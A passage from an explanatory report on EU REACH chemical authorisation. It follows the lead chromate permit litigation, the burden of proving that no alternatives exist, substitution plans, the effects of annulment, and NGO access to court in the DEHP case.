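|---|---|---|---|
| Mixing pigment into solvent-based paint | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Painting metal in industry | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Painting metal or marking roads, by professionals | 7 years | 4 years | 21 May 2019 |
| Mixing pigment into premixes for plastic | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
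| Colouring plastic in industry | 12 years | 7 years | 21 May 2022 |
| Marking roads with hot-melt material | 7 years | 4 years | 21 May 2019 |

The permit also had conditions. DCC could sell no more than 2,100 tonnes of the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes of the red each year, so that sales would not exceed the amounts in its application. Workplaces had to run a programme for choosing and maintaining protective equipment and training people to use it. Nobody could use the pigments for road marking in a country that had already banned them for that purpose.

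Two further conditions dealt with the doubt about alternatives. Customers could use a lead chromate only if their product needed a level of technical performance that no other substance could achieve. They also had to send ECHA a detailed justification of their need for the pigment by 30 June 2017, almost ten months after the Commission granted the permit. For the four uses with a seven-year review period, DCC then had until the end of 2017 to report to the Commission and define the authorised uses more precisely.

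These conditions had a practical purpose, because a refusal could have ended production of some specialised products that had no substitute, and customers knew better than the Commission which products those were. But the Commission was permitting the uses before collecting the evidence. Until the reports came in, each customer would judge for itself whether it still needed the pigment.

### The General Court's judgment

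On 28 November 2016, Sweden asked the General Court, which hears such challenges first, to annul the permit. Denmark, Finland and the European Parliament supported Sweden, and ECHA later backed the Commission on appeal. The four environmental groups began a separate case in 2017, after the Commission refused to reconsider the permit, according to ClientEarth's *Media reaction* (2021).

Sérafin's case note *Une interprétation stricte des conditions nécessaires à l'octroi d'une autorisation*, from the University of Toulouse Capitole, divides Sweden's main argument into three parts. Sweden claimed that the Commission had not made its own assessment, that it had granted the permit without proof that alternatives were lacking, and that it had tried to make up for the missing proof with conditions and short review periods. On 7 March 2019, in case T-837/16, the General Court annulled the permit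 because of the missing proof. It did not rule separately on the other two parts, although it discussed the conditions in its reasoning about proof.

The General Court first decided that the applicant must prove that no alternative exists. Article 60(4) does not say who has this burden, so the court read it together with a passage in the preamble to REACH. If the Commission has examined all the evidence and still cannot tell whether bismuth vanadate would work on cranes, it must therefore refuse DCC a permit. DCC would get the permit if the objectors had the burden of proof. Neither the Commission nor a rival company has to prove that bismuth vanadate would work. ClientEarth's *A fresh coat of paint on the analysis of alternatives*, a guide to the judgment written with ChemSec, draws this point from paragraphs 79 and 89.

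The Commission nevertheless has to investigate. The judges held that it cannot consider only what the parties submit, and that it must examine alternatives more closely if outsiders contradict the applicant. Before adopting SEAC's opinion, it must check that the committee's reasoning is complete, consistent and relevant, and ask the committee about any gaps. The burden of proof decides the outcome only if significant doubt remains after the Commission has investigated.

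The General Court also said that the Commission may grant a permit if the remaining uncertainties are negligible, but only after examining enough substantial and reliable information in detail. The Commission may not grant one on the basis of mere hypotheses.

The judges found that the Commission had not met this standard for the lead chromates. Member states and companies had reported that alternatives existed, SEAC had acknowledged uncertainties, and the Commission had recorded its own doubts in the permit. To investigate further, the Commission had mainly asked DCC for more information, and DCC's answers had not clarified which uses lacked an alternative. The Commission had also failed to explain why the alternatives Sweden proposed could not be used.

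The General Court held that the Commission may not use conditions or review dates to leave open whether the applicant qualifies for a permit.

The Commission had a textual argument for its short review periods, because Article 60(8) requires it to consider the analysis of alternatives when setting them. But an alternative that will be ready later is different from one that may already be on sale. If a paint maker is testing a new pigment and expects results in four years, the Commission can be sure that no alternative exists today and set a four-year review period. DCC's critics, however, were describing paints that customers could already buy.

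In the Swedish Chemicals Agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019), an agency official welcomed the ruling as good for companies that were already developing less dangerous products. AkzoNobel, for example, had paid to reformulate its paints, and the permit allowed its competitors to avoid that expense.

### The argument that all technical assessment is uncertain

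The Commission appealed in May 2019. The Court of Justice, which hears appeals on points of law, ruled on 25 February 2021 in case C-389/19 P. It rejected all three of the Commission's grounds for overturning the judgment but kept the permit's effects in place until the Commission made a new decision.

The Commission no longer disputed that applicants have the burden of proof. It argued instead that the General Court had demanded an impossible level of proof by requiring a refusal whenever uncertainties remained. The Commission said that any scientific or technical assessment is uncertain because new information may later disprove it.

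This is right as a general statement about science. DCC could not test every combination of pigments on every product, and no search could prove that nobody had found a better one. If every doubt led to a refusal, the Commission could never grant a permit on the socio-economic route, which the EU's legislators created so that it could grant some. Yet paragraph 79 of the General Court's judgment, read on its own, seems to require refusal whenever there is any doubt.

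The Court of Justice answered that paragraph 79 concerns who loses if the proof falls short, not how much proof is needed. For the level of proof, it pointed to other paragraphs of the judgment. There, the General Court had accepted negligible uncertainty but ruled out permits based only on assumptions that the available information contradicted or failed to confirm. The General Court had therefore not required absolute certainty from either DCC or the Commission.

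The Commission's argument also does not fit the facts, because its doubts about lead chromates were not ones that arise in every application. Named companies said they had replaced the pigments in particular products, and several countries had marked their roads without them. The Commission could have investigated these claims by comparing the alternative paints with what each product required. A doubt that applies equally to every applicant is not a good reason to refuse one of them, but a specific and credible report that a substitute is already in use needs an answer.

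A more serious difficulty is that applicants cannot know in advance what counts as negligible. The problem grows with the breadth of the application. Suppose that one use covers 20 products and that the evidence makes it 95% likely, for each product independently, that no alternative exists. The chance that none of the 20 has an alternative is then:

0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36, or 36%.

To be 95% sure about all 20 products, the applicant would need to be about 99.7% sure about each. The courts did not use percentages, and real products are not independent, since one new pigment might work in several of them. But the example helps explain why the General Court warned, in paragraph 94 of its judgment as reported by ClientEarth, that an applicant that defines its uses broadly risks losing the whole application because of doubt about one part. DCC could have reduced this risk by applying separately for the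 specialised products and dropping those for which its competitors already had substitutes.

The General Court also held that an applicant must assess alternatives at the stage where the substance performs its function. DCC's application listed mixing pigment into paint as a separate use, but the pigment has no function at that stage. The relevant comparison is between finished products, such as two painted cranes. A company that sells a pigment therefore needs evidence from its customers before it applies, and collecting it can be expensive. The expense here results from DCC's choice to cover so many products in one application.

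### Whether the permit covered only uses without alternatives

The Commission also claimed that the courts had misunderstood the permit. It said it had authorised only those uses in the application for which no alternative could match the pigments' performance. On this view, the condition removed the doubt, because any product with an adequate substitute fell outside the permit.

The Court of Justice of the European Union held that this was not a true restriction. The Commission had only repeated the legal requirement that no suitable alternative exist, and nobody could tell from the wording which uses the permit covered. A building permit that applied "only if the building is safe" would have the same defect, because the authority would not have checked the building.

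The deadline for customers' reports confirmed that the Commission had asked for evidence about alternatives after authorising the uses. Article 60(4) requires it to establish that no alternative is available before it grants a permit.

The Commission warned that the ruling could prevent it from limiting permits by objective criteria, such as the function a pigment has to perform, and leaving national authorities to check compliance. The judges did not rule out such limits. If a permit covered only paint that must keep a specified colour for ten years on metal at a specified temperature, inspectors could check whether a use fell within it. Before granting that permit, the Commission would have to establish that no suitable alternative could meet those requirements or come close enough.

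### The rule of zero performance loss

The Commission's remaining argument was that deciding whether an alternative is technically feasible requires first deciding how much loss of performance to accept. It said this was a policy choice within its discretion, which judges should overturn only for a manifest error. For the lead chromates, it claimed to have decided to accept no loss at all. Alternatives were on the market, but none performed as well, so the Commission said it had no doubt that all of them failed.

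The first step in this argument is sound. Laboratory tests can measure the difference between a replacement paint that fades after 12 years and an original that lasts 15, but they cannot show whether 12 years is enough. That depends on what the paint is for and how hard it is to repaint.

But the account of a zero threshold did not match the permit. If the Commission had rejected every alternative that performed less well, it would have had no reason to write that it was difficult to establish whether feasible alternatives existed, or to shorten the review periods for that reason. The Court of Justice found that the permit itself showed persistent uncertainty. It added that the General Court had relied on the Commission's assessment rather than substituting its own.

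The judges then concluded that the permit would also have been unlawful if the Commission really had applied a zero threshold. One purpose of REACH is to replace substances of very high concern. A general rule against any loss of performance would add a condition that is not in the law and would probably prevent replacement.

DCC's own analysis illustrates why, since DCC noted there that no two pigments are identical and that choosing one involves a compromise between several properties. Suppose that an alternative is as durable and opaque as a lead chromate and withstands more heat, but is slightly paler. Under a zero threshold, it fails because it is worse on one property. An applicant that compares enough properties can almost always find one on which its own substance is best, even if no customer needs the difference.

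The Court of Justice could have dismissed the appeal without ruling on zero loss, because it had already found that the Commission was uncertain. The ruling is still a clear statement from the EU's highest court. The Court rejected zero loss "as a matter of principle", so an applicant can probably still show that a particular product cannot tolerate any loss. For example, even a small difference could matter if a warning coating has to meet a legal standard and every alternative falls just short of it.

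### What the courts left open

The courts did not say how much lost performance above zero is acceptable. According to ClientEarth, the General Court also did not define technical and economic feasibility in detail. The Court of Justice did not decide how closely judges should examine a threshold that the Commission has set and explained. The Commission pointed to a separate General Court judgment from April 2019, in which the judges reviewed an assessment of alternatives only for manifest error. If that approach holds, the Commission may have considerable freedom to choose a threshold above zero, as long as it investigates properly and gives its reasons.

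The European Commission set out its own test when it refused DCC's application in *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022 refusing an authorisation* (2022). An alternative that performs less well is normally unfeasible if the applicant shows that neither the applicant nor its customers could cope with the loss of performance through reasonable additional effort. For a crane manufacturer, that effort might mean blending two pigments or repainting more often. The test fits the judgment better than a zero threshold does, because the applicant has to explain why a difference matters. But the Commission did not say how much extra work or expense is reasonable, only that it depends on the circumstances.

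In the same decision, the Commission concluded that DCC had not met its burden of proof. It relied on consultation responses from other paint makers and their customers, and on the fact that some countries had phased out the pigments decades earlier. Much of this evidence had been available in 2016. SEAC reached the same conclusion as before, but this time the Commission disagreed.

The boundary between negligible and significant uncertainty is still disputed. The charity ClientEarth argues in *Lead chromate case & SEAC* (2021) that SEAC should label every remaining uncertainty as negligible or significant, and find against the applicant if any is significant. Its criticism of a 2013 SEAC paper, still in use at the time, follows from the judgments, because that paper let the committee respond to doubts about alternatives by recommending a shorter review period.

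ClientEarth treats outsiders' reports of feasible alternatives as enough to create significant uncertainty, which goes further than the judges did. The General Court required the Commission to look more closely at such reports, but an applicant can still answer them. If it couldn't, a competitor could block a permit just by claiming that its own product works.

It is also unclear what evidence can show that a level of performance is necessary. The Commission can check a legal safety standard or a certified test. ClientEarth would accept customers' requirements as evidence only if the applicant documents them, shows that most customers share them, and proves that those customers knew about the hazardous chemical and how well the alternative performs.

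SEAC has accepted looser evidence in some cases. In an opinion on the industrial chemical MOCA, it noted that customers would accept an alternative only if it performed as well in every respect. In another, on chromium trioxide for decorative car parts, it relied on claims about what buyers find attractive. SEAC member Jean-Marc Brignon disagreed because the applicant had not convincingly shown that the detailed appearance of a few metal-plated parts affected demand for the whole car. If customers' preferences are enough to define the performance a product needs, an applicant can bring back the zero threshold by reporting that its customers will accept no loss of performance.

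## Proving that no suitable alternative exists

How much a company on the socio-economic route has to prove about alternatives depends on how it describes its use of the substance.

### Defining the use

According to ECHA's guide for applicants, *How to apply for authorisation* (2021), the name of a use should ideally state what the substance does, what the end product is and which market it serves. Federal-Mogul, for example, applied to use chromium trioxide to plate piston rings for car and truck engines. If it had applied to plate metal parts in general, its application would also have covered bathroom taps, and a good substitute for chromium trioxide on taps could have kept it from getting the permit for piston rings.

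ECHA's committees give one opinion on each use and do not divide a broad use into narrower ones. ECHA therefore tells applicants to identify any products that already have a substitute and state that the application does not cover them.

A use can still include many products if their technical requirements are the same. Souriau, which makes electrical connectors, applied for three uses of hexavalent chromium. The first covered the coating of connectors that have to exceed international standards, such as those for aircraft and nuclear plants. The second covered coatings that only have to meet the standards and the special requirements of harsh environments. The third covered the etching of composite connectors. If a substitute met the ordinary standards but not the higher ones, Souriau could lose authorisation for the second use and keep it for the first. This protection requires more paperwork,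 because each use needs its own analysis.

The applicant then has to consider every way of performing the substance's function, including changes that make the function unnecessary. For example, a steel part that needs a coating against rust could perhaps be made of stainless steel instead. ECHA warns applicants not to overstate their requirements, because often no replacement has exactly the same properties, but a combination of substances or techniques might work.

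ECHA also separates technical objections from economic ones. If two substitutes do the job when used together but cost more, the applicant should treat the cost as an economic problem. ECHA suggests the same treatment when customers dislike how a product looks. A company whose chromium-free car trim is slightly duller would then have to estimate the sales it would lose rather than simply call the alternative a technical failure.

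### The Commission's note of May 2020

Before the General Court's ruling, the Commission considered only whether an alternative was feasible for the applicant. The European Commission's *Assessment of Alternatives* (2020), a note dated 27 May 2020, added an earlier question: whether a suitable alternative is available "in general", meaning to companies in the EU. Such an alternative has to meet three criteria, which the Commission took from the judgment:

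- It is safer than the Annex XIV substance, taking protective measures into account.
- It is technically and economically feasible in the EU, and not only in a laboratory or under exceptional conditions.
- It is available. Manufacturers can produce enough of it, or companies can put the technology into operation, and they can meet the legal requirements for selling it.

Companies must also be able to use the alternative by the sunset date, or by the date of the Commission's decision if the application came in late. A substitute that is still in development does not count, however advanced the work is.

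ECHA generally accepts that a substitute is unsuitable on safety grounds if it is at least as hazardous as the original, for example because it is also on the Candidate List. An exception might apply if the company would need far less of the substitute or could contain it much better.

If a suitable alternative is available in general, the Commission then considers whether it is feasible for the applicant and its customers. ECHA defines economic feasibility by the change in costs and revenues, not by whether a particular company can afford the switch. If a substitute adds €100,000 a year to a factory's materials costs but saves €40,000 on ventilation, monitoring and waste disposal, the applicant should count a net cost of €60,000 a year. Boliden Kokkola, a Finnish zinc producer that used an arsenic compound, showed that its alternatives were technically feasible but uneconomic.

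The two questions lead to the outcomes below. The first three rows are based on a flow diagram in ECHA's guide, and the last follows from the General Court's rule on the burden of proof.

| What the evidence shows | Socio-economic route | Adequate control route |
|---|---|---|
| No suitable alternative is available in general | Permit possible without a substitution plan, if the benefits outweigh the risk | Permit without a substitution plan |
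| A suitable alternative is available in general, but is not feasible for the applicant or its customers | Permit possible with a credible substitution plan, if the benefits outweigh the risk | Permit with a substitution plan |
| A suitable alternative is available and feasible for the applicant | The Commission must refuse | Permit with a substitution plan |
| Significant doubt remains about whether the applicant could use an alternative | The Commission must refuse | Doubt about alternatives does not prevent a permit |

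The second row is hard to reconcile with the wording of Article 60(4), which allows a permit only if there are no suitable alternatives. The General Court accepted it because the law also requires the Commission to consider whether alternatives are feasible for the applicant. A company can therefore keep using a carcinogen after its competitors have stopped, if it can explain why it cannot switch yet and plans to do so.

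### A coating for pumps and aircraft

Suppose a company uses a carcinogen to put a wear-resistant coating on pump shafts and aircraft landing gear. The carcinogen has no safe threshold, so the company can seek authorisation only by the socio-economic route. A competitor already sells pump shafts with a safer, sprayed coating. The sprayed coating has also worked on landing gear in laboratory tests, but no aircraft manufacturer has approved it.

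If the company applies for a single use, "wear-resistant coating of metal parts", the pump shafts put the whole application at risk. The sprayed coating is available in general, and it is also feasible for the company if the company could buy the spraying equipment at a reasonable cost. The Commission would then have to refuse the permit for the landing gear as well as the pump shafts.

If the company applies for landing gear separately, its application falls in the first row of the table. The Commission can then grant a permit without a substitution plan, because an alternative that works only in the laboratory is not yet suitable. The company should leave the pump shafts out of the application and switch them to the sprayed coating.

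Now suppose the company's pump shafts are six metres long, the competitor's equipment can handle only shorter ones, and a larger machine would take three years to build and test. Pump shafts would then fall in the second row, and the company could get a permit with a plan to install the larger machine.

The company might instead apply for "pump shafts longer than five metres". No competitor coats such shafts safely, so the use as defined belongs in the first row and needs no plan. A narrow definition protects an applicant from doubts about unrelated products, but it can also hide that the rest of the industry has switched to alternatives. An assessor therefore has to check whether the limits of a use reflect a real technical difference.

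Whether a suitable alternative exists can also change while a permit is in force. If an aircraft manufacturer approves the sprayed coating and starts using it on its own landing gear, the coating becomes available in general. The permit holder would then need a substitution plan when it applied to continue, even if its own customers had not approved the coating.

### What makes a substitution plan credible

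The European Commission expects a substitution plan to set out steps and dates, justify them, identify what could delay them and consider how the applicant would respond. The plan can include research to make an alternative feasible for the applicant.

SEAC considers whether the plan is credible for the review period it recommends and consistent with the rest of the application. For example, if a company claims in its socio-economic analysis that it would have to close because a substitute is ten years away, but says in its plan that it will switch in four, SEAC has reason to doubt one of the two documents.

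Liberty Galati's application for its tinplate works in Liège shows what SEAC accepts. Steelmakers use hexavalent chromium to stabilise the surface of tinplate for food cans. The company had been looking for a replacement since 2000. It listed 24 candidates and explained why it had rejected 23. It had already converted two production lines to the other, a treatment based on zirconium and titanium. Its plan allowed up to two years from 2024 for customers to test the new tinplate, up to two more for commercial production, and one to two years, partly overlapping, to phase out chromium.

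ECHA's committees also noted weaknesses in the plan in their opinion of December 2023. The company had taken over the plan from ArcelorMittal, the previous owner of the works. Production had stopped in August 2022, and the company did not expect to restart it until early 2024. Tests by can makers could last five years and could fail each time a can was opened, and the plan left no time to start again after a serious failure. SEAC still found the plan credible, partly because money had already been spent on new lines, and recommended the review period the company had requested, until the end of 2027.

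Substitution plans are harder for suppliers to write, because their customers have to carry them out. A supplier of a hardener, for example, cannot promise when an aircraft company will finish testing a replacement. In March 2020, because of the General Court's judgment, the Commission gave the representative of a Chinese supplier of MOCA, a carcinogen that hardens polyurethane, six months to produce a plan for an application that was already pending, according to REACHLaw's *Substitution Plan*. A year later, SEAC was reportedly doubtful about a plan from MOCA suppliers that covered industries as different as aviation, ceramics and paper (EcoMundo, *Upstream authorisation dossiers*, 2021).

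Limburgse Urethane Castings, a Belgian company, had more success with its 2020 application to keep using MOCA in rollers for metalworks and in parts for offshore energy. The case belongs in the second row of the table, based on the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 15.11.2023 granting an authorisation* (2023). Other companies in the EU had adopted alternatives to MOCA, but these performed less well and still needed research and customer trials to meet the standard this company's customers required. SEAC considered the substitution plan credible, and the Commission concluded that the company had met its burden of proof. The permit's review periods end in late 2030 for the metalworks rollers and late 2032 for the offshore parts, which would take longer to bring to market with an alternative. The European Commission (2023) used the same reasoning in another MOCA permit.

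The permit requires the Belgian company to record its progress, any departure from the plan and what it did in response. The company has to show these records to national authorities on request and include them in its review report. But the permit sets no penalty for missing a date in the plan. The main pressure on the company comes from the next review, when it will have to explain any delay to the committees.

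EEB and ChemSec (2024), two environmental organisations, want to make substitution plans compulsory for companies that use the most harmful chemicals until a ban takes effect, but do not want these plans to justify a permit. They argue that the present system already disadvantages suppliers of safer alternatives, and that relying on promises to substitute might not help. The concern is reasonable, because a supplier cannot sell a substitute to a customer with permission to wait seven years. But if a plan could never support a permit, the Commission would have to refuse companies that are still converting their factories. Enforceable dates would deal with part of the problem without forcing those companies to stop.

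### Whether SEAC grades its doubts

The General Court's distinction between negligible and significant uncertainty is useful only if someone decides which uncertainties are negligible. SEAC is the obvious body to decide this, because it examines the evidence first.

In May 2019 ClientEarth and ChemSec complained that SEAC was answering the wrong question on its opinion form. The question was whether suitable alternatives were available, so SEAC could answer "no" simply because nobody had proved that one existed. The groups proposed replacing it with the question of whether the applicant had provided reliable evidence that no suitable alternative existed for any of its uses. They also wanted SEAC to find against applicants that did not know what their customers used a substance for, even if the supply chain was complex.

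However, SEAC was not always too lenient. The European Environmental Bureau (EEB, 2019) reminded the REACH Committee in a letter that SEAC had found two applicants, Grupa Azoty and Deza, had not shown that alternatives to the plastic softener DEHP were unavailable. The Commission had drafted permits for some of their uses anyway.

By October 2021, ClientEarth acknowledged that the Commission and SEAC had made progress by defining "available in general" and asking for substitution plans whenever an alternative met that definition. But SEAC still did not systematically identify and grade uncertainties. In its opinion on the Belgian MOCA application, SEAC noted that it was uncertain whether and when the company would find a successful substitute, but did not decide how much this mattered. In its opinion on the plating company Hapoc, SEAC suspected that the applicant had overestimated how long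 some steps would take, yet still called its plan credible.

These two doubts have different consequences. If nobody knows whether the Belgian company will ever find a substitute, that weakens its plan but, if anything, supports the claim that no feasible alternative exists. Hapoc may be able to switch sooner than it says, so that doubt affects how long it needs the permit. ClientEarth is right that SEAC should have explained the significance of both doubts, but neither alone shows that the Commission had to refuse a permit.

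SEAC's form has since changed in the direction the groups wanted. In the version ECHA used for the tinplate opinion in December 2023, one question is whether "the applicant has demonstrated" that it has no feasible alternative. Separate questions cover whether there is information that feasible alternatives exist in the EU and whether the substitution plan is credible for the recommended review period. SEAC also uses the courts' term in the opinion, where it states that it found no uncertainty large enough to affect its conclusions and that any remaining ones are therefore "negligible".

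This is an improvement, but it is a single verdict on all the uncertainties together. In the same opinion, SEAC wrote that the shutdown made it unclear whether the company would finish replacing chromium within the review period. The question on the form was whether the plan was credible for that period, but SEAC did not explain why this uncertainty was negligible. It noted only that the company could apply for more time. A short list of the main uncertainties, with a grade and a reason for each, would let the Commission and outsiders check the conclusion.

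The form also asks about alternatives with a "similar level of performance". This test is looser than the one the Court of Justice rejected, which allowed no loss of performance, but it still compares the alternative with the hazardous substance rather than with what the product needs.

Some of ECHA's advice was also slow to change. The 2021 guide still warned that uncertainty about the scope of a use "may lead to a shortening of the review period" or to refusal. The General Court had already ruled out a shorter period as the remedy when the uncertainty is about whether part of the use has an alternative.

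### The difficulty of proving an absence

Applicants may overlook a substitute, and even a promising one may need years of work. HSE's *REACH*, a consultation page from Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes an account from an applicant that asked for permission to use MOCA for 12 years under the country's own version of REACH. Despite extensive research, the applicant had not found a replacement for MOCA in the roller coverings it made. One difficulty was that the mixture has to stay liquid long enough for workers to pour large volumes. Another was that rollers made without MOCA would have to compete with imported ones made with it.

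Other companies have to wait for someone else's approval. The drug company Eli Lilly used a carcinogenic solvent to make a medicine, and it explained in its application how its marketing authorisations would have to change if it used a new process. Food cans need long tests because customers may keep them on the shelf for five years.

The 2020 criteria allow for such delays. A substitute that has not passed the necessary tests is not yet feasible for the applicant, which can make what ECHA calls a bridging application to cover the time it needs to switch. The courts do not require absolute certainty, so the applicant can rely on a proper search, explaining which options it considered, how it tested them and why they failed. If a competitor has already switched, the applicant mainly has to explain why its own factory or customers are different, which it should know better than anyone.

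The long timescales create an incentive problem, because applicants control much of the testing. A company that starts late can truthfully report that it has years of work left. SEAC therefore needs information from competitors and from companies that sell substitutes. In a case about the flame retardant HBCDD, SEAC concluded from the consultation and a meeting with the parties that a replacement would be available earlier than the applicants had estimated, and it recommended a shorter review period than they wanted.

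But this check works only if outsiders take part. ChemSec reports that competitors, customers and suppliers of alternatives often do not know about the consultations, because most companies do not routinely check ECHA's website. When the company Gruppo Colle applied, suppliers of alternatives found out so late that SEAC lacked key information when it gave its opinion. In 2019, the consultation instructions referred participants to the guidance for applicants. ClientEarth and ChemSec thought this gave the false impression that participants had to write a full analysis themselves. In the tinplate case, SEAC received only two comments, both from trade associations that supported the application.

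## What happens when a permit is annulled, and who can ask for it

If outsiders miss the consultation or the Commission misjudges their evidence, the main remaining check is a lawsuit. Sweden won such a lawsuit in March 2019. The judgment left DCC free to sell lead chromates with fewer restrictions than before, although the parties had assumed that DCC would have to stop selling them at once.

### Why DCC could go on selling

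The Commission had argued that annulment would amount to a ban, and the other parties had accepted this. The General Court also expected the annulment to end DCC's sales. It acknowledged that this could seriously harm the company but considered the harm justified because the pigments endanger health. For the same reason, it refused the Commission's request to keep the permit's effects in place temporarily. Environmental groups welcomed the ruling for overturning DCC's permission to supply European markets, according to ClientEarth's *EU Tribunal deems lead chromates authorisation illegal* (2019).

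They had all overlooked Articles 56(1)(d) and 58(1)(c) of REACH, which let a company that applied on time keep selling until the Commission decides. The annulment removed the Commission's decision, so DCC's application was pending again and DCC could keep selling. If DCC had applied three days later, it would have missed the deadline and the annulment would have stopped its sales.

The annulment also removed the permit's restrictions, including the yearly tonnage limits and the programme for protective equipment. Two uses that were about to end could now continue, because their end date no longer applied. The permit for road marking and for metal painting by professionals ran only until 21 May 2019, eleven weeks after the judgment, and DCC had not filed the review report it needed to continue.

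On appeal, the Commission admitted its mistake. It had also asked for a stay of the judgment and other interim measures. In the resulting order of 21 November 2019, which is in ECHA's list of court cases, the Vice-President of the Court of Justice expected that outright annulment would leave DCC free to sell until the Commission made a new decision.

The Commission, whose permit had been annulled, asked the judges to keep its restrictions in force to protect health. Sweden, Denmark and Finland opposed the request, although granting it would limit DCC's sales.

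The Court of Justice of the European Union agreed with the Commission on this point in February 2021. Article 264 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) allows judges to preserve some or all of the effects of an act they annul. The Court found that losing the tonnage limits and the end date for the two lapsed uses would increase the risk of serious and irreparable damage to health and the environment. The permit was still unlawful, but its terms would apply until the Commission made a new decision.

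### The refusal of March 2022

Almost 13 months later, on 17 March 2022, the European Commission refused DCC, by then renamed DCL Corporation, a permit for the four uses that had not lapsed. Because DCC had failed to prove that alternatives were lacking, the Commission did not need to compare the benefits with the risks. The REACH Committee supported the refusal, although 23 member states had voted there for the permit in 2016.

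The refusal took effect when the Commission notified DCC, and it gave customers no extra time to use up their stocks. DCC could no longer sell the pigments in the EU for any of the six uses, and customers could no longer rely on its permit. Manufacturers abroad could still export goods coloured with lead chromates to Europe, unless another law prevented it.

DCC was able to sell the pigments for six years and ten months after the sunset date. The refusal came nine weeks before the 2016 permit would have run out for the four remaining uses, so Sweden's victory barely shortened the permit's original term, though it stopped DCC from extending the permit on the same evidence. It had a larger effect on later applicants, who now have to meet the standard of proof the courts set.

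### Allowing or forbidding use while an application is pending

A permit system needs a rule for the time between the application and the decision. REACH lets applicants who file on time keep using the chemical while they wait, but makes those who file late stop. Each rule changes what applicants and regulators gain from delay.

If use is allowed while the Commission decides, even a company that expects a refusal has a reason to apply. Switching to an alternative would cost the hypothetical plating company €1 million a year, while an application costs about €200,000 per use. If the Commission decided more than 15 months after the sunset date, as it did with DCC's first permit, the company would save about €1.3 million by delaying the switch, even if the Commission then refused. The company would also have little reason to hurry when SEAC asked for more information.

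The Commission is also under little pressure to decide quickly, because the applicant can keep working. Delay harms exposed workers and competitors that have already paid to switch. It also postpones protective conditions. RAC recommended the programme for respirators and other equipment in December 2014, but DCC's customers did not have to follow it until the Commission granted the permit 21 months later.

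Forbidding use would reverse these incentives. Applicants would try to file early and answer questions quickly, and a weak application would no longer gain them time. But a company with a good case would suffer from delays it did not cause. If the plating company had no alternative, a 15-month stoppage would cost it almost €8 million in lost profit and prevent about 0.03 expected deaths among its workers. Some companies would close before the decision came. The Commission could in effect refuse a permit by doing nothing, without having to give reasons that a court could review. Or it might approve applications too quickly in order to get factories running again.

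The choice also affects what a court can achieve. If use is allowed while the Commission reconsiders the permit, the Commission controls how long the use continues after a successful challenge. Forbidding use during that period means that annulment stops it immediately, so judges may hesitate to annul a permit on which many jobs depend.

Allowing use is defensible for most workplace carcinogens, because their harm accumulates slowly and a mistaken shutdown is expensive. The argument is much weaker if a few months of use could cause severe damage, or if the decision takes many years.

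There are options between the two. In EU pesticide law, an expiring approval can be extended only if the delay in renewing it has causes beyond the applicant's control. In *Pollinis France v Commission* (2025), a campaign group challenged one such extension, for the pesticide ingredient boscalid, before the General Court of the European Union. With a similar condition in REACH, applicants would no longer benefit from answering slowly. The EU could also make RAC's recommended safeguards binding as soon as the committee adopts its opinion. The Court of Justice did something like this for DCC when it let sales continue under the old permit's limits.

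### Who can go to court

Member states and the European Parliament can ask the EU courts to annul a permit without showing that it affects them. Sweden did so with the lead chromates permit, and the Parliament later won a case over chromium trioxide, as reported in Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice annuls authorisation for use of chromium trioxide*. Companies can challenge decisions addressed to them, such as refusals, and have also sued over the listing of substances in Annex XIV.

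Campaign groups usually cannot challenge a permit directly. Under Article 263 TFEU, private parties generally have to show that a decision addressed to someone else concerns them directly and individually, which a group defending public health can rarely do. Such groups cannot go through national courts either. Those courts can refer questions about EU law to the Court of Justice, but a group would first need a national measure to contest, and a permit takes effect without one, as ClientEarth's *Internal review procedure* (2019) explains.

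Groups instead use the Aarhus Regulation, which applies an international treaty on environmental information and access to justice to the EU's own institutions. A qualifying group first asks the European Commission to reconsider its decision, a step called internal review. If the Commission refuses, the group can challenge the refusal in the General Court. By July 2019, only 10 of 41 requests had been admissible, according to ClientEarth. The EU amended the regulation in 2021, and the Commission now also accepts requests from members of the public who meet certain conditions.

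### The DEHP case

DEHP softens PVC plastic and is toxic for reproduction. Three recycling companies applied in August 2013 for a permit to sell recycled PVC that contained it. They described the DEHP in their waste as a largely unwanted impurity, though it could reduce the amount of fresh softener their customers had to add. RAC found that the companies had not shown adequate control of the risk to workers. SEAC supported a permit on the socio-economic route despite deficiencies in the companies' analysis, and the Commission granted one in June 2016. The permit excluded products such as toys and food packaging, and limited DEHP to 20% of the recycled material by weight.

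ClientEarth requested an internal review that August. The Commission rejected the request in December, and ClientEarth sued in February 2017. It lost in April 2019, four weeks after Sweden won its case in the same court. By then the permit's four-year review period had ended.

In *ClientEarth v Commission* (2019), the General Court of the European Union first held that it could not annul the permit, because only the Commission's refusal to review the permit was before it. It also had no power to order the Commission to revoke the permit. To stop the recycling, ClientEarth would have had to win in court and then persuade the Commission to change its mind.

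The General Court also limited ClientEarth to arguments it had already made in its request. In that request, the group had written that DEHP had no technical function in the waste. In court, it argued that a company "uses" a substance only by actively introducing it into an industrial process. The judges rejected this as a new argument and added that it was wrong anyway, because REACH defines use broadly enough to cover every ingredient of a processed mixture.

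According to ClientEarth, this prevents groups from adapting their arguments to the Commission's reply. It also objected that a court could consider flaws in an application only if the Commission had endorsed them in that reply, so the Commission could avoid scrutiny by not mentioning them. MRF (2021), a case commentary from the University of Copenhagen, is less pessimistic. To reject a request, the Commission has to defend the assessments that the group attacks, and the judges then examine those assessments indirectly. But this indirect examination cannot lead to the annulment of the permit.

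On appeal, ClientEarth complained mainly that the Commission had left a second hazard of DEHP, hormone disruption, out of the balance of benefits and risks. Denmark had submitted evidence of this hazard, and ECHA added it to DEHP's Candidate List entry in December 2014, 18 months before the Commission granted the permit. The Commission left it out because DEHP's Annex XIV entry still mentioned only reproductive toxicity.

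Advocate General Juliane Kokott, who advised the Court of Justice on the appeal, thought the Commission should have considered DEHP's hormone-disrupting properties. She proposed annulling the refusal to review the permit, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-458/19 P ClientEarth v Commission* (2021). But the Court dismissed the appeal on 6 October 2021, holding that only the properties in Annex XIV count. Three months later, an updated Annex XIV listed DEHP for hormone disruption too.

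Ribes Ortega (2023), in *The Law Is Elastic but Does Not Bend*, considers the outcome predictable because applicants need to know in advance which risks they must address, but criticises it as too literal. The Court's rule protects applicants from changes to the risks they must address, but it also allows the Commission to approve a use without weighing a danger that ECHA has already formally recognised.

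### How closely the judges look

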